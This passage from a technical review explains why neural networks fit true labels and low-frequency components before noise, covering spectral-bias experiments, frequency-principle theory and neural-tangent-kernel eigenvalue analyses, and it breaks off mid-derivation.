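To study training after the linear phase, they trained an 18-layer network and compared it with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. The shallower networks explained 0.68, 0.72 and 0.72 of its performance at the corresponding points in training, versus 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40 for random classifiers of equal accuracy. The phases were less distinct with four and six layers, and the number of layers is only a rough measure of complexity.

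### What later experiments confirmed and qualified

*Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reproduced the basic observation with an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, which eventually fit nearly all of its labels, even under heavy corruption, while its accuracy on clean test data declined. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, give an example of how a learned pattern resists noise. They trained a network on clean labels, then trained it further on a single photograph of a deer labelled "cat". The network took 99 steps to fit the wrong label, compared with two for a network first trained with 50% label noise.

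Other researchers filled the gap in the 2017 evidence by tracking correct and wrong labels separately. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned addition from examples that included false sums such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models learned to add correctly before they learned the false answers.

Networks do not fit patterns before noise on every task or with every training method. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on addition modulo 113 with some labels wrong. In the first epochs, accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly before accuracy on the correct ones. The same happened with a three-layer network on MNIST. Liu and Lu computed each step from the whole training set, and suggest that wrongly labelled examples can then produce larger gradients. Arpit and colleagues, who found the opposite order, used small random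 batches, so the training method may explain some of the difference.

Later work also complicated the use of random labels as a model of memorisation. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that networks trained on random labels do more than memorise. Their weights still align with the main directions of variation in the images, which can speed up later training on real labels. According to Wei, Zhang and colleagues in *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), researchers still have no widely accepted definition of memorisation, and many use "memorising" to mean simply "fitting". Vitaly Feldman's stricter definition measures how much more likely a network is to predict an example's label when that example is in the training set than when it is left out.

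### The trouble with "simple patterns first"

Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns first. This would be circular if "simple" meant "learned early", so the word needs an independent definition, as does "informative" in the account by Dong and colleagues. Arpit and colleagues' one-epoch test doesn't provide one, because it counts an example as easy if the network classifies it correctly after one epoch.

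Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of a 50-layer network on ImageNet from different starting points and found that they learned the photographs in nearly the same order. With shuffled labels, the common order disappeared. AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, learned a standard image dataset in a different order from neural networks, so how easy an image is to learn depends on the learner as well as the image.

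The critical sample ratio and the linear classifier avoid the circularity, but each captures only part of what "simple" might mean. The ratio describes the network's decisions rather than the pattern in the labels. It also starts low when a network trains on pure noise, so a low value doesn't show that the network has learned anything useful. Linear classifiers are simple by an independent standard, but they describe only the first phase of training. For the later phases, Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that the right measure of complexity is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and the initial weights.

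Zhang and colleagues had already tested another possible explanation for generalization, the size of the weights. Among linear models that fit the training data exactly, gradient descent started from zero finds the one whose weights have the smallest norm. But when they preprocessed MNIST images with a wavelet filter, the norm of that solution rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved.

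Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that a better choice of measure would not solve the problem, because whether a single function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. The family sin(αx) has only one parameter but infinite capacity by a standard measure. Classical theorems link good generalisation to the limited capacity of a whole class of functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of individual functions. Calling a network's preference "simplicity" therefore makes an assumption about the data sound like an established principle. The paper discusses networks that interpolate, but the objection applies equally to the order of learning. Even if networks learn simple functions first, someone still has to show that simple functions predict well on the task at hand.

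Researchers have since proposed several definitions of simplicity that don't refer to learning order. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the length of the shortest description. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses the relative size of a function's highest derivatives. A function can be simple under one definition but not another. The parity function, for example, has a very short description but only high response frequencies. Whether networks learn simple functions first could therefore depend on the definition.

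The claim that networks learn signal before noise is easier to test than the claim that they learn simple patterns first, because an experimenter who corrupts the labels knows which ones are wrong. Frequency offers a similar advantage as a measure of simplicity, because it can be calculated from a known target function before training begins.

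## Low frequencies first: the Fourier experiments of 2018–2021

In the summer of 2018 two groups independently trained networks on targets made of waves of known frequency and found that the networks fitted the low frequencies first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, called this spectral bias, and Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, called it the frequency principle. In both papers, frequency refers to how rapidly a network's output varies with its input, rather than how rapidly pixel values vary across an image.

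### Fitting a sum of sine waves

Rahaman and colleagues' first target was a sum of ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1:

λ(z) = Σᵢ Aᵢ sin(2πkᵢz + φᵢ)

The frequencies kᵢ were 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, and the phases φᵢ were random. The network had six layers of 256 ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. The researchers trained it for 80,000 steps on 200 evenly spaced points. Each step used all 200 points, so random batches can't explain the results. Every 100 steps, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output and divided the strength of each wave by its amplitude Aᵢ in the target. They averaged the results over ten runs with different phases.

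With all amplitudes equal to 1, the network fitted the waves in order of frequency, slowest first. The researchers then made the amplitudes increase steadily with frequency, from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The fastest wave contributed 100 times as much to the target's mean square as the slowest, yet the network still fitted the slowest first. Hanada's informal explanation of early stopping, in which a network first learns whatever lowers the loss most, would predict the opposite. The result agrees better with the linear model, where the fitted fraction of a mode depends on its eigenvalue and not on its size.

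Xu and colleagues saw the same low-to-high order with sin(x) + 2 sin(3x) + 3 sin(5x), its values rounded to multiples of 2. On other simple targets, they tried ReLU and tanh activations and trained with both plain gradient descent and Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. According to *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, the order also appears with quasi-Newton methods such as L-BFGS, which use estimates of the loss's curvature.

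The starting weights matter more. When Xu and colleagues drew them with a standard deviation of 0.1, the network's initial output was almost flat, and the trained network predicted well between the training points. With a standard deviation of 10, the initial output fluctuated strongly, and the network learned frequencies in no clear order. It still fitted the training points, but its output fluctuated widely between them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the limits of a finite sample, which cannot constrain frequencies above a certain threshold, so a network tends to keep the content it started with at those frequencies. Good predictions in these experiments therefore depended on starting with little high-frequency content as well as on learning it late.

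Rahaman and colleagues also tested how well a trained network retains each wave when its parameters are disturbed. They added a random vector of fixed length to the parameters, measured how much of each wave remained, and averaged over 100 such vectors. The high-frequency waves faded under smaller disturbances than the low-frequency ones. They concluded that high frequencies need finely tuned parameters, which occupy a small part of parameter space. This test examines the network after training, so it supports the claim about learning speed only indirectly.

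### The spectral-decay theorem

A ReLU network is a continuous function made of linear pieces. With one input, its graph is a chain of straight segments that meet at kinks. In a Fourier transform, a kink produces waves whose amplitude falls like 1/k² as the frequency k rises, faster than the 1/k decay produced by a jump.

Rahaman and colleagues extended this to networks with d inputs, whose linear pieces are regions with flat faces. They proved that the network's Fourier amplitude at frequency k falls like k^−(Δ+1), where Δ is a whole number from 1 to d that depends on the direction. In almost every direction Δ = d, so the amplitude falls like 1/k^(d+1). The decay is slowest, 1/k², in directions at right angles to a face. The constant in front is at most the number of regions times the network's steepest slope.

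They offered two explanations for spectral bias based on this theorem. One is that the size of the weights limits the steepest slope, and the weights can only grow gradually during training. In the sine-wave experiments, the weight matrices did grow as the network fitted higher frequencies.

The other explanation concerns the training error. Let r̃(k) be its component at frequency k. The target is fixed, so r̃(k) changes only when the network's own component f̃(k) changes, and f̃(k) changes only through the parameters θ:

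|dr̃(k)/dt| = |∂f̃(k)/∂θ| · |dθ/dt| = O(k^−Δ)

The first factor falls one power of k more slowly than f̃(k), because a small movement of a kink shifts the phase of its waves in proportion to k. The second factor, the speed at which the parameters move, is the same for every k. The error at frequency k therefore changes at a rate that falls at least as fast as k^−Δ.

This is an upper bound for large k with an unspecified constant, so it cannot rank two particular frequencies such as 5 and 10. It also limits only the rate of change, so the minimum time to fit a wave depends on the wave's amplitude too. With one input, the rate is at most C/k for some constant C. If all the waves have equal amplitude, fitting one takes time at least proportional to k. But if the target's amplitudes fall like 1/k², as they do for a curve with kinks, the bound's minimum time gets shorter as k rises.

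Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, make the same distinction between the rate of change at a frequency and the time needed to reach a given error. They studied models that add up fixed basis functions with adjustable weights. They found conditions under which a lower frequency is learned first, but did not show that it always is. They also separated two reasons a model might fit little of a wave. The model may be unable to represent most of the wave, or it may be slow to learn the part it can represent.

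Another experiment by Rahaman and colleagues suggests that the first reason matters for networks too. They used a single sharp spike as the target because it contains all frequencies equally. Adding layers greatly improved the fit at high frequencies, and adding width helped less. When they tightly capped the size of each weight, the network failed to learn the high frequencies at all.

### Adding waves to the labels of handwritten digits

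A full Fourier transform is impractical for images with 784 pixels, so Rahaman and colleagues tested MNIST indirectly. They took digits from two classes, with targets of 0 and 1, and added a wave to the target:

target(x) = label(x) + β sin(k‖x‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector of 784 numbers, so the wave's value depends only on the image's distance from the all-black image. The researchers trained the same six-layer network on these targets and measured its validation loss against the clean labels of other images.

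A low-frequency wave raised the validation loss, and a larger amplitude raised it more. With a high-frequency wave, the loss fell early in training and then climbed, and its minimum barely depended on the wave's amplitude. This dip was more pronounced at higher frequencies. One would expect this pattern if the network learned the digits first and a high-frequency wave afterwards.

To check this, the researchers used the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel to split the target into patterns that run from smooth to rough across the training images. For evenly spaced points on a line, these patterns resemble sine waves of increasing frequency. They then added noise that was much stronger in the rough patterns than in the smooth ones. The loss against the clean labels was lowest at about step 200, when the network matched the clean target and had not yet learned the rough patterns. This time they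 measured that loss on the training images, so the dip means that the network had recovered the correct targets for those images, but it does not measure performance on new ones.

These experiments show that stopping training early can keep a network from fitting high-frequency noise. But the experimenters chose the noise's frequency, so the experiments cannot show that the errors in ordinary datasets are also high-frequency.

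### When the data lie on a curve

The frequency of a pattern depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. Rahaman and colleagues demonstrated this with a flower-shaped curve in the plane:

γ(z) = (1 + ½ sin(2πLz)) · (cos(2πz), sin(2πz))

As z goes from 0 to 1, the point γ(z) travels once around a flower with L petals, or around a circle if L = 0. The target was again a sum of sine waves in z, with frequencies from 20 to 200, but the network's input was the two coordinates of γ(z). As the number of petals rose from 0 to 16, the gap in learning speed between low and high frequencies shrank and the total error fell faster.

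The distance from the centre of the flower helps explain this. It varies smoothly across the plane, but it rises and falls L times along the curve. A network can therefore produce fast oscillations along the curve from a function that changes slowly across the plane. (Roughly, the frequency along the curve is the frequency in the plane multiplied by how fast the curve moves in that direction.)

A curved arrangement of the data can also make noise easier to fit. In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained two identical networks to fit random numbers. One network received MNIST digits that an autoencoder had compressed to 64 numbers and reconstructed, while the other received random points on a flat 64-dimensional surface. The network with the digits fitted its targets faster.

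*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that spectral bias is a preference for the main patterns of variation in the dataset, which often happen to have low frequencies. In its toy example, the network receives waves whose frequencies are scattered around a chosen value μ. When μ is zero, the network learns low frequencies first, but otherwise it learns frequencies near μ before lower ones. The analysis assumes very deep networks that stay close to a linear approximation.

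### The projection and filtering methods

Xu and colleagues wanted to measure the learning order on real images without adding anything to the labels. Their 2019 paper used two methods. The projection method, which their group had introduced in 2018, looks at frequencies along a single direction:

1. Find the first principal component of the training images, which is the direction p in pixel space along which they vary most.
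2. Reduce each image xⱼ to one number, p·xⱼ, which is its position along that direction.
3. Choose one of the network's ten outputs and take the Fourier transform of the matching labels yⱼ along p: ŷ(k) = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ exp(−2πi k p·xⱼ).
4. At intervals during training, do the same with the network's outputs to get ĥ(k), and calculate the relative error |ĥ(k) − ŷ(k)| / |ŷ(k)|.

The network still trains on whole images, and the projection only measures its progress. Xu and colleagues applied the method to a fully connected network that reached 96.3% test accuracy on MNIST and a convolutional network that reached 72% on CIFAR-10. They tracked selected frequencies where the labels had a clear peak, and in both networks the relative error fell first at the lowest of these. Other outputs and other directions gave similar results. Both networks used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification,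 which penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class. *Frequency Principle in Deep Learning with General Loss Functions* (Xu, 2018) had already reported the same order on MNIST with that loss.

The labels were also strongest at low frequencies along the directions examined, and the training set closely matched the full dataset there, so what a network learns early on these datasets does hold for new images. But because the low-frequency components were the largest, the test cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of amplitude. The sine-wave experiments in which amplitude rose with frequency separate the two better.

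A single direction also covers very little of a space with 784 dimensions, let alone the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image. The filtering method takes in all directions at once by replacing each label with a weighted average of the labels of similar images:

yᵢ(low) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2δ)

The weights for each image add up to 1, and a larger δ gives more weight to distant images. Averaging like this keeps the slow variation in the labels and removes the fast variation, so it separates low frequencies without a Fourier transform. The high-frequency part is whatever remains, yᵢ − yᵢ(low). Xu and colleagues split the network's outputs with the same weights and compared the relative errors of the two parts:

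e(low) = ‖y(low) − h(low)‖ / ‖y(low)‖, and e(high) = ‖y(high) − h(high)‖ / ‖y(high)‖

If e(low) is smaller than e(high) during training for many values of δ, the network is fitting low frequencies first. They found this for a fully connected network on MNIST, and for a small convolutional network and VGG16 (a standard 16-layer image classifier) on CIFAR-10. The low-frequency error fell much faster in every case.

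Results are more convincing at smaller δ, because when δ is very large, the low part is close to the average label of the whole dataset, which a network can match without using the images. The Gaussian weights also separate the two bands only gradually. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), Kiessling and Thor later refined this kind of measurement by using the sinc kernel as the weighting function instead.

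### From smooth activations to slow high frequencies

Xu and colleagues gave a simple theory for a network with one hidden layer of tanh units. Because tanh is smooth, it has very little high-frequency content. The Fourier transform of a single unit tanh(wx) falls with frequency k roughly as exp(−c|k|/|w|) for some constant c. If the weight w is small, even a modest increase in k makes both the component and its effect on the gradient far weaker. Xu and colleagues proved that, for any two frequencies not yet fitted, the lower one contributes more to the gradient of every parameter for nearly all sufficiently small input weights. This result covers the start of training from small weights but not what happens after the weights have grown.

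Luo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks of any depth. They used squared error, split the loss L into the part below a cutoff frequency η and the part L⁺ above it, and asked how much of the change in the loss comes from the upper part. For the initial stage of training, they proved that

|dL⁺/dt| / |dL/dt| ≤ C η^−m

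The exponent m depends on how many times the activation function, the target and the data density can be differentiated. With s bounded derivatives, m can be as large as 2s − 1, so smoother functions allow the bound to fall faster with frequency. For tanh, s has no limit, so m can be any whole number if the target and the data density are equally smooth. For ReLU, s = 1 and the bound falls only like 1/η.

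They proved similar bounds for two later stages. The intermediate-stage bound covers a period in which the loss falls by at least half, and the bound grows with the square root of the period's length. The final-stage bound requires training to converge to a minimum at which the loss is zero and curves upwards in every direction. Overparameterised networks usually lack such a minimum, because some changes to their parameters leave the loss unchanged. Both bounds also require m to be at most s − 1, which rules out ReLU, although they present their results as covering ReLU networks.

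The theorems are weaker evidence for a learning order than they first appear. A smooth target has little strength at high frequencies, so high frequencies make up little of the initial loss. Even if the error at every frequency shrank by the same percentage at each step, high frequencies would account for only a small share of the fall in the loss, and the bound for the initial stage would still hold. The theorems also describe training on the full distribution of the data, not on a finite sample with wrong labels. The experiments and the kernel theory, which gives each component its own rate, remain better evidence for a difference in relative speed.

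### Better classifiers and steeper boundaries

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured modern image classifiers with the two substitutes for a Fourier transform described earlier, waves in the labels and blends of two photographs. The relationship they found between a function's frequency and its quality was more complicated than "lower is better", which the experiments so far might suggest.

For the label test, they moved some of each label's probability from the correct class to all ten classes equally, using a wave S(x) between 0 and 1 to set the amount. They then subtracted the validation loss against these altered labels from the loss against the clean ones. A larger difference means that the network has learned more of the wave. At a fixed frequency, wider networks learned the wave more easily.

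For the blending test on CIFAR-10, they compared paths between two photographs of the same class with paths between photographs of different classes. They used 200 pairs of photographs for each of the ten classes and 200 for each of the 45 pairs of classes. Along each path, they took the Fourier transform of the network's outputs and calculated the share of its strength at frequencies above a fixed cutoff. During training, this share rose on paths between classes and fell on paths within a class.

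Among six architectures, the more accurate ones tended to have higher frequencies between classes and lower frequencies within each class. More training images, better data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images) and self-distillation (training a new network of the same design on the outputs of an earlier one) all widened the gap between the two and raised accuracy. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, widened the gap and raised accuracy when the blending was mild, but narrowed the gap and lowered accuracy when it was strong.

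A function with flat plateaus and steep edges would behave like this. It needs high frequencies to separate the classes, but its output should not change when a cat in the image moves slightly. The rule that networks learn low frequencies before high ones therefore describes the function as a whole, and the order can be reversed within a class.

On ImageNet, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested ten networks and again saw the gap widen during training. Within-class frequencies fell in ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, but rose in CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention, though more slowly than between-class frequencies. ResNet-50 also had higher frequencies within classes whose photographs were more varied, which suggests that a diverse class needs a more complicated function. These are correlations, and a blend of two photographs is not a natural image, so the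 study does not establish that the change in frequencies improved accuracy.

### Label noise is spread over all frequencies

Xu and colleagues' 2018 paper used the frequency principle to explain early stopping. They trained a network on 300 points from a sine wave whose values were rounded to multiples of 0.5, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. The test loss fell and then rose. When the loss was lowest, the network had captured the main low-frequency peak, and after that it began to fit the noise at higher frequencies. The Fourier transforms of the training and test data agreed only around that peak.

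It is tempting to conclude that noise has a high frequency. But as Rahaman and colleagues point out in a footnote, independent noise is white, meaning that its expected strength is the same at every frequency. To see why, suppose that the noise εⱼ on each label has mean zero and variance σ² and does not depend on the noise on any other label. Its component at frequency k is

ε̂(k) = (1/n) Σⱼ εⱼ exp(−2πi k xⱼ)

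Squaring the size of this sum gives a term for every pair of labels. Terms that pair two different labels average to zero because the noise in those labels is independent. The remaining n terms contribute σ²/n² each, so the expected square is σ²/n for every k. The same argument works for any set of orthogonal patterns of equal length, including the eigenvectors of a kernel. In the example with eight photographs, one wrong label likewise changed the weights of all eight patterns by the same amount.

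Flipped labels need a small correction because the errors they introduce do not have mean zero. If labels are +1 or −1 and each flips independently with probability p, the expected label is 1 − 2p times the correct one. The signal shrinks by that factor, and the rest is independent noise with variance 4p(1 − p), which again spreads evenly over the patterns.

Early stopping helps with white noise because the signal is concentrated in a few patterns while the noise is spread across all of them. On 300 evenly spaced points, a slow sine wave of amplitude 1 has a mean square of 0.5, all of it in one pattern. Noise of standard deviation 0.1 has a mean square of 0.01 divided among 300 patterns, or about 0.00003 in each. A network stopped after fitting only the smoothest tenth of the patterns would have the whole wave and a tenth of the noise. Most of the noise lies at higher frequencies than the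 signal because most of the patterns do. But stopping early can't remove the noise in the smooth patterns without losing the signal there too.

This calculation depends on the errors being independent. If annotators regularly mistake huskies for wolves, similar photographs get the same wrong label, so the error changes little between similar images. Such noise can be concentrated at low frequencies, where a network would learn it early. The low-frequency waves that Rahaman and colleagues added to the digits were noise of this kind, and they raised even the minimum validation loss.

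## Why some components are faster: the kernel theory, from 2018

The Fourier experiments showed the order in which networks learn components but gave no formula for how fast they learn each one. In 2018 a theory of very wide networks supplied that formula. The components in this theory are the eigenvectors of a matrix instead of sine waves. The matrix depends on the training inputs and the network's design, so we can calculate the speeds before training starts.

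### From a network to the linear equation

Write ∇f(x) for the list of derivatives of the network's output f(x) with respect to its parameters. This gradient is the direction in which the parameters should move to raise the output on x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied the inner product of two such gradients:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

When the neural tangent kernel (NTK) between two inputs x and x′ is large and positive, adjusting the parameters to raise the network's output on x also raises its output on x′.

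For n training examples, let K be the n × n matrix with entries Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n, and let rⱼ = yⱼ − f(xⱼ) be the error on example j. If the loss is half the average squared error, one step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

Δθ = (η/n) Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ)

For a small step, the output on example i changes by about ∇f(xᵢ) · Δθ, which equals η Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ rⱼ. The labels stay the same, so the errors follow

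r ← (I − ηK)r

This is the equation for a linear model, where ∇f(x) is x and K = XXᵀ/n. In a network, the gradients change as the parameters move, so K generally changes at each step. But if K stays fixed, everything that follows from the linear equation also holds for the network, and the error in mode i is multiplied by 1 − ηλᵢ at each step. One small difference is that a network's initial outputs are usually random, so the starting error is the labels minus those outputs.

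Width keeps K nearly fixed. Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ · x)

Here σ is the activation function and each aᵣ is +1 or −1. Each unit's effect on the output is of order 1/√m, so training moves its weights by only about 1/√m. That movement changes the output by about 1/m, but m such changes can add up to a change of order 1. The network can therefore fit its labels while each unit's weights and the gradients barely change.

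Jacot and colleagues proved a version of this for fully connected networks of any depth. As the layers get wider, the kernel at the start of training approaches a limit that depends on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial parameters. It then stays at that limit throughout any fixed period of training. The proof that it stays there assumes a smooth activation function, although their experiments used ReLU. In one experiment, the kernel grew noticeably over 200 steps when the layers had 500 units, but hardly changed when they had 10,000.

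They also calculated the three largest eigenvalues for 512 MNIST digits, which were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to an almost constant pattern, so a very wide network would correct its average output about 42 times as fast as it fits the next pattern. To test the predicted speeds, they trained networks on a target that differed from the networks' initial output only by the second pattern. The wider the network, the more closely its error followed the predicted exponential decay. Narrower networks learned faster than predicted, possibly because their kernels grew during training.

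### Why agreement between examples makes learning fast

An eigenvalue has a simple meaning in terms of gradients. If v is an eigenvector of length 1, its eigenvalue is

λ = vᵀKv = (1/n) ‖Σᵢ vᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)‖²

If we treat v as a set of labels, each example pulls the parameters in the direction vᵢ∇f(xᵢ), and λ measures the strength of the combined pull. When all the gradients have length g and every vᵢ is +1/√n or −1/√n, λ is g² if the pulls all point in the same direction and g²/n if they are at right angles to each other. With 10,000 examples, the network therefore learns the first kind of labelling 10,000 times as fast as the second.

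*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) used this idea to explain, without Fourier analysis or a fixed kernel, why networks learn patterns before noise. A network might be able to improve its answer on each of two examples in two equally good ways, one common to both examples and one specific to that example. When gradient descent adds the two examples' gradients, the common direction counts twice, so the parameters move further in the direction that helps both.

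*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates this with a linear model and two tiny datasets. In the "random" dataset, each of four training examples has one feature that no other example has. The "real" dataset is the same except for an extra feature that matches the label in every example. On the real dataset, the average gradient for this shared feature is four times as strong as for any other feature.

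For the random dataset, the kernel XXᵀ is the identity matrix, so the model learns all labellings equally fast. For the real dataset, XXᵀ = I + yyᵀ, where y is the list of labels. The true labels are therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 5, and the model learns them five times as fast as any pattern orthogonal to them, which has eigenvalue 1. After full training from zero weights, the model's output for an unseen fifth example is 80% of the correct value on the real dataset and zero on the random one. If one of the four training labels in the real dataset is wrong, the model's output for that example first moves towards the correct label and only later towards the wrong one.

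Chatterjee tested the idea on MNIST by shuffling the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training images. A network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units eventually fitted every label in each case. It learned the unchanged labels about as fast as those in the original dataset, and the changed labels about as fast as those in the fully shuffled dataset. The separate training curves for correct and wrong labels are direct evidence about what a network learns first.

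Chatterjee also estimated how much each group contributed to the fall in the loss at each step. With 25% or 50% of labels shuffled, the images with unchanged labels contributed more at first, and those with changed labels more later. This switch did not occur when Chatterjee assigned the images to the two groups at random. It also did not occur with 75% of labels shuffled, because the changed labels greatly outnumbered the unchanged ones. The estimates used only 400 examples and 600 weights. Chatterjee described the difference per example over the first ten steps as "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

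The coherent-gradients account also gives a reason to expect the fast components to generalise. If many examples support a direction, removing one of them hardly changes it, so the trained network depends little on any single example. Learning theorists call this stability, and it implies that training error and test error are close. Stability doesn't imply that the labels are true, since examples mislabelled in the same way also have aligned gradients. According to *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), Chatterjee and Zielinski themselves concluded from later measurements that the link between aligned gradients and generalisation "is complicated".

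### True labels, random labels and the slowest labels

Nothing so far guarantees that the true labels of real images lie in the fast modes. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) measured directly whether they do in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*.

They used two classes from MNIST and two from CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images from each dataset and labels of +1 and −1. Their network had one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units and no bias terms (adjustable constants added to each unit's input). They trained only the hidden layer. For images scaled to length 1, the limiting kernel of this network is

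H(x, x′) = x · x′ (π − φ)/2π

where φ is the angle between the two images. The fraction (π − φ)/2π is the probability that a random ReLU unit is active on both. The kernel is 1/2 for two identical images, 1/6 for images 60 degrees apart and 0 for images at right angles. It does not involve the labels.

Arora and colleagues proved that, if the network is wide enough and starts with small enough weights, its training error stays close to the value predicted by the linear equation with this kernel. They then calculated the eigenvectors for the real images and projected three sets of labels onto them:

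| Labels | Where they lie among the eigenvectors | Speed of training |
|---|---|---|
| True | Mainly those with the largest eigenvalues | Fast |
| Random | Spread almost evenly | Slower |
| Equal to the bottom eigenvector | Entirely in the one with the smallest eigenvalue | Extremely slow |

The results were similar for both datasets, and they explain why Zhang and colleagues found that random labels take longer to fit. The third set of labels was a fixed pattern with no added randomness, yet the network learned it more slowly than random labels. Learning speed depends on which eigenvectors the labels lie along, not on whether the labels were drawn at random.

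Arora and colleagues also linked the eigenvalues to test error. For a fully trained network, they bounded the error on new data by roughly

√(2yᵀH⁻¹y / n) = √((2/n) Σᵢ (vᵢ · y)²/λᵢ)

Here H is the kernel matrix for the training images, without the division by n, and vᵢ and λᵢ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Labels in slow modes make the bound larger because λᵢ is in the denominator. The bound grows because the network's weights have to move further to fit these labels, which allows for a more complicated function. As Arora and colleagues replaced more labels with random ones, the bound rose along with the test error. They randomised the test labels in the same way, so the test error measures how well the network predicts equally noisy labels, not how well it recovers the true ones.

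### Why most random noise is slow

Independent random labels, like white noise, have the same expected strength in every mode, so the top k of n modes contain about k/n of the total strength. With 10,000 examples, a network that has fitted only the top 100 modes has fitted about 1% of the random labels' total strength.

Suppose each of 10,000 correct labels is flipped with probability 0.2. The signal shrinks to 0.6 times its original size and makes up 36% of the labels' total strength, and noise makes up the other 64%. Suppose also that the correct labels lie entirely in the top 100 modes, and that training stops when the network has fitted those modes and barely begun to fit the others. The network has then fitted all of the remaining signal and about 1% of the noise. Its output on a typical training image is 0.6 times the correct label, plus or minus about 0.08. It therefore classifies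 nearly all the images correctly, including the roughly 2,000 with wrong labels.

The network fits most of the noise slowly because most of the modes are slow. The benefit of stopping at this point depends on the calculation's assumptions that the correct labels lie in a few modes and that the eigenvalues fall sharply after those modes. If 10% of the signal were in the slow modes, the network would not yet have learned that part.

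The other assumption is that labelling errors are independent, which real ones often are not. In *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2020) assembled 426,500 small images for the ten CIFAR-10 classes from the keyword searches that had originally found them. About half of the labels were wrong. This noise was easier to fit than labels flipped at random, as one would expect if more than k/n of it lay in the top k modes. It also reduced test accuracy less, possibly because many of the wrongly labelled images, such as a screenshot labelled "dog", did not resemble any of the ten classes, so learning them had little effect on predictions for the test images.

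An 18-layer network still fitted correct labels faster than wrong ones. After about 30 epochs, it had fitted nearly all of a subset known to be correct, but only about 65% of all the training labels. Yilmaz and Heckel say it had fitted "only very few" of the wrong ones, but if half the labels were correct and the network had fitted all of those, it must also have fitted about 30% of the wrong ones. The gap in speed is large, but the k/n rule would seriously underestimate how much of this noise the network learns early.

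### How fitting time grows with frequency

In general, we can only find the eigenvectors of K numerically. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) worked out a formula for them when the inputs are spread evenly over a circle or sphere. The kernel then depends only on the angle between two inputs, so rotating all the inputs leaves it unchanged. On a circle, this makes the eigenvectors sine and cosine waves. On a sphere, they are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of those waves.

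For a network with one hidden layer and bias terms, a wave on the circle with odd frequency k ≥ 3 has eigenvalue 1/(π²k²). For even k, the eigenvalue is (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²), which is nearly the same when k is large. Fitting time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so doubling a wave's frequency makes it take about four times as long to learn.

To test this, Basri and colleagues trained networks on single waves until the error fell to 5% of its initial value, and estimated how the number of training steps grew with k. The networks with five and ten hidden layers had only 256 units per layer.

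| Inputs and network | Predicted growth | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, one hidden layer | k² | k^1.94 |
| Circle, five hidden layers | k² | k^1.94 |
| Circle, ten hidden layers with skip connections | k² | k^2.11 |
| Sphere, one hidden layer | k³ | k^2.87 |
| Sphere, ten hidden layers with skip connections | k³ | k^3.13 |

The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer, so the close match for deeper and much narrower ones is more informative. A deep network trained with cross-entropy on a classification version of the circle task also came fairly close, at k^2.34.

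For higher dimensions, they estimate that the fitting time grows roughly as k^d. This matches the results for the circle and the sphere if d is the number of input coordinates, two for the circle and three for the sphere. (In their notation, d is the dimension of the surface, which is one lower.) With ten coordinates, doubling a high frequency would multiply the fitting time by about 1,000.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) treated this problem more generally in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*. They proved that, for any input distribution, wide networks reduce the error along each eigenfunction of the kernel at a rate set by its eigenvalue. They also found that low-frequency components need fewer examples and less width, as well as less time. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere with a d-dimensional surface, their lower bound on the eigenvalue at frequency k is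 of order k^−(d+1) or d^−(k−1), whichever is larger. The second expression applies when the dimension is much larger than the frequency, as it usually is for images, and each increase of 1 in k then divides the bound by d.

Basri and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier theory. Without bias terms, a network with one hidden layer cannot represent any odd frequency from 3 upwards. To see why, write a ReLU unit as

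σ(w · x) = ½ w · x + ½ |w · x|

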